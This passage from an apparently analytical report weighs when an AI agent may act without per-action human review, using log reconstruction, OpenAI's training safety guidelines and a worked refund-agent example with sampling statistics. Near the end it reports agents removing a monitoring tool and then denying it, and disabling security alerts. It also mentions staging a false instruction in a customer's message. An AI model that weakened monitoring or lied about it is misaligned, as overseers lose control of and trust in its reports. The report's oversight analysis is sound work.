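OpenAI faced a much larger burden. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security required substantial engineering and delayed research, and that monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. This burden is a reason to ask for only as much reconstruction as the action requires, but a weaker reason to skip reconstruction for an agent that can cause serious harm, particularly if the team can fix its logs within a few weeks and then ask again for more autonomy.

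### Who makes reconstruction a condition

Nakrani's version of the rule requires a team to meet six conditions before an agent may act without a person reviewing each action. For any run, the team must be able to determine what the agent observed, its reasoning and decisions, its full state at each step, its tool calls, and the memories that influenced it. The team must also be able to replay the run both unchanged and with a fix. If the team fails any of the six conditions, it must refuse the increase in autonomy, however capable the agent is.

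Taken literally, this requirement would rule out many agents built on commercial models, because the providers hide the models' full reasoning. Examining a sample of runs also could not show that the requirement holds for "any run". Khare asks what an agent did, why, at what cost and with what permission, but does not make greater autonomy depend on the answers.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. The body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. Under Zheng and colleagues' scheme, the level drops by one if the organisation can't accept the risk. Neither scheme requires anyone to reconstruct past runs, although ExxonMobil counts unalterable records among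 the safeguards for its data system.

OpenAI's published conditions have become more detailed since July. In August it allowed paused work to resume only after assessing each workload, and many workloads had to wait for more secure environments. Help Net Security also reports that staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false positive. This resembles the refusal rule, because a failure to explain what happened is enough reason to stop, but it applies to alerts during a run, not to decisions about how much autonomy to grant.

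On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and expects rigorous ones to be harder to make for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

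The proposal includes several measures related to records:

- Developers would keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says would make incident investigations more reliable.
- A run would pause automatically if nobody responded in time to a high-priority alert.
- Someone from another team would write a "dissent report" looking for weaknesses in the safety case, and the training team would have to respond.
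- Each of the senior leaders reviewing the case could veto the run, and auditors would have enough access to check the case's claims.

The last two measures come from a Chinese news report by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover training, not the deployment of a finished model. Zvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would be enough for a sufficiently advanced AI.

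By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI also evaluates how well its monitors detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

Neither these OpenAI documents nor the EU and US laws discussed earlier explicitly require a developer to refuse more autonomy to an agent whose runs it can't reconstruct. In October, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for managing incidents in which agents escape control. The recommendations described in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* concern testing safeguards and routing network access through a monitored gateway. Other laboratories and regulators may have adopted the refusal rule, but the explicit version here comes from a consultant who can't enforce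 it.

### A procedure for deciding

The procedure below is original to this report, and nobody has tested it on real decisions. An organisation may reasonably choose stricter or looser pass marks.

1. List the actions that would lose a person's check, and the automatic checks and limits that would remain.
2. Use the table below to choose the level of reconstruction these actions require.
3. Ask a reviewer who did not build the agent to reconstruct a random sample of runs, using only the record.
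4. Ask the same reviewer to reconstruct the known failures, and count the results separately.
5. Grant the increase, narrow it or refuse it, according to pass marks chosen before the review.
6. Withdraw the extra autonomy if recording stops.

Reach means the most harm the agent could do before anyone noticed. The table uses three of the four levels described at the start of the report, and each level includes the ones before it.

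| | Narrow reach | Wide reach |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Known outcome | Readable trace |
| Hard to undo | Readable trace | Restart with a change |

Playback is a good way to check any record that has to support a restart, though the table does not list it separately.

The shop compares its ledger with its orders once a week. At 10,000 refunds a month, the agent would issue about 2,300 between checks, worth $460,000 at $200 each. The shop has no reliable way to get money back from customers, so it needs to be able to restart runs with a change.

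The reviewer then asks the same six questions about every run:

1. What was in the context when the agent requested the refund?
2. What did the agent do before and after the request, and what results did it receive?
3. Which person or rule permitted the refund?
4. Does the recorded outcome match the payment ledger?
5. Does a strict playback finish without a mismatch?
6. Can the reviewer restore the state from just before the request, in an isolated copy?

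A run counts as reconstructed only if the reviewer can answer the first three questions from the record and the answer to the last three is yes. The questions don't cover why the model made its choice, because a shop that uses a commercial model often can't find out directly. If a refund was wrong, an engineer can use the restored copy to test possible reasons.

The reviewer shouldn't ask the agent's developers to fill gaps in the record, because the developers may remember things it lacks and may have left the company by the time of a real incident. At the shop, the reviewer could be an engineer from another team, working with an accountant. A second reviewer can review ten of the same runs without seeing the first reviewer's answers. The shop could also adopt OpenAI's idea of a dissent report by asking someone to write the best case against the increase in autonomy.

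OpenAI has signed agreements giving four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to its models and internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Outside reviewers still depend on the company for access. In the earlier pilot, METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary of their findings and could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed from it.

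### Fifty-nine random refunds

To be 95% confident that it can reconstruct at least 95% of runs, the shop needs a reviewer to reconstruct all of 59 randomly chosen runs. If the true share were only 95%, the chance of reconstructing all of n random runs would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. To show with the same confidence that at least 99% of runs can be reconstructed, the reviewer would have to reconstruct all of 299.

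If the reviewer draws 59 refunds at random from the payment ledger and can reconstruct all of them, the shop has met its first pass mark.

If the reviewer had failed on one run, the shop could not have added runs until the result looked better. A sample of 93 runs with one failure also meets the 95% standard, but only if the shop had planned to use 93 from the start. If it began with 59 and added 34 more after finding one failure, the chance of passing at either stage would be about 7.5%, not 5%, if the true share were 95%.

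The result of 59 out of 59 is also compatible with a serious problem. If the reviewer could reconstruct 95% of runs, the shop would have no usable record for 500 of its 10,000 refunds each month. These could include most of the wrong refunds, because crashes and timeouts often damage both the run and its log.

The random sample provides almost no evidence about this. Of the 3,991 refunds the shop paid during the trial, three were wrong, and a random sample of 59 had about a 4% chance of including any of them.

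### Why the shop refuses

The shop knows of 12 failures from the trial, counting the nine requests the employee rejected and the three wrong refunds she approved. It includes the rejected requests because nobody would stop similar ones under the plan. The reviewer can reconstruct seven of the 12.

In three of the other five, the harness crashed before it saved its latest entries, so the context behind the request is missing. In the last two, the trace is complete, but nobody kept the version of the order that the agent read, so the reviewer can't restore the state.

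The shop reconstructed seven of the 12 known failures, or 58%, with a 95% interval of about 32% to 81%. If it could reconstruct 95% of failures, it would get a result this poor only about twice in 10,000 such reviews. The shop had decided in advance that it would need to reconstruct every known failure, so it refuses the increase, and the employee continues to approve refunds.

The team has a reasonable argument against this decision. Twelve failures in 4,000 requests would mean about 30 in 10,000. If each cost the shop $100, the total would be $3,000 a month, which is less than the $8,300 it spends on approvals. On these figures, the plan would save about $5,300 a month.

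But the average is reliable only if future failures resemble past ones. The shop can't explain five of the 12, and customers may be able to trigger one of them deliberately, for example by including a particular sentence in a complaint. If that sentence spread online, the shop could lose far more than $3,000 before its next weekly check. If the team needs six weeks to improve its records, keeping the employee's approval until then will cost about $11,500. The shop considers this worth paying to avoid a possible loss of $460,000, although a shop with stronger automatic checks might decide differently.

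Narrowing the plan doesn't help much. If the payment service limited the agent to $500 a day without approval, the shop could lose at most $3,500 in a week. The shop could then treat the agent's reach as narrow and require only readable traces. The two failures with complete traces would meet that requirement, but the three with missing contexts would not. At $48 per refund, the agent could also issue only about ten of the more than 300 daily refunds without approval.

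### What would reverse the decision

The team can fix both causes of the missing records. The harness can save every entry outside its own memory before it continues, and the order database can keep old versions and return a version number with each lookup. These changes won't restore the five incomplete records, so the team needs new evidence that the fixes work.

Waiting for more real failures would take too long. Even if the reviewer could reconstruct all of the next 12, the shop could be 95% confident only that it can reconstruct at least 78% of failures. The team should also stage failures in an isolated copy, for example by crashing the harness after a refund request, delaying the payment service until the run times out, shortening an order record, or putting a false instruction in a customer's message. The reviewer shouldn't know which fault the team used, so that the shop can also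 check whether the reconstruction is correct.

The shop would grant the increase if three conditions were met:

- The reviewer reconstructs 59 of 59 staged failures and identifies the faults correctly.
- The reviewer reconstructs every real failure that occurs after the repairs.
- A new random sample of 59 refunds also passes, because the repairs changed the harness.

Staged failures may be easier to reconstruct than real ones, because the team can stage only the problems it has thought of. The shop could account for this by starting with a daily limit of $2,000 and raising it after a month without unexplained failures.

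The shop could also decide differently if it needed to reconstruct less. If it paid refunds as store credit that it could cancel for seven days, it could undo most mistakes after the weekly check. Readable traces would then be enough, although some customers would dislike the delay.

### Withdrawing autonomy when recording stops

If the shop later grants the increase, the harness should pass a refund request to an employee whenever the log store does not confirm that it saved the request and its context. The shop does not need the grace period that an airline gets when a recorder breaks.

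The agent must not be able to change this rule or the software that enforces it. The Vanguard USA, citing The Verge, reports that a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a monitoring tool from a user's code at OpenAI because a reference example didn't include one, then denied it when the user asked. In another incident, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent turned off automatic security alerts on Slack, citing an earlier instruction not to send Slack messages to OpenAI's team. An agent can weaken oversight in these ways without planning to escape it, so the shop should test its recording from outside, for example by sending a harmless test request every few minutes and checking that it appears in the log.

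The approval should also expire when the agent changes. Feng and colleagues would require developers to renew an autonomy certificate after changes to the model, prompts, tools or environment, with a quicker review for minor updates. At the shop, correcting a spelling mistake in the refund policy might require only a few replays, but a new model would need a new trial because the old failures came from a different system.

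The shop will also find fewer failures once the employee stops reviewing small refunds, even if the agent makes just as many. She found nine of the 12 known failures, so without her the shop might have known of only three. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI looks for problems its first automatic screening missed by sending a random 5% of the activity that passes for further review. If the shop did the same with its 10,000 monthly refunds, the employee would check 500 a month, which would take about 17 hours at two minutes each.
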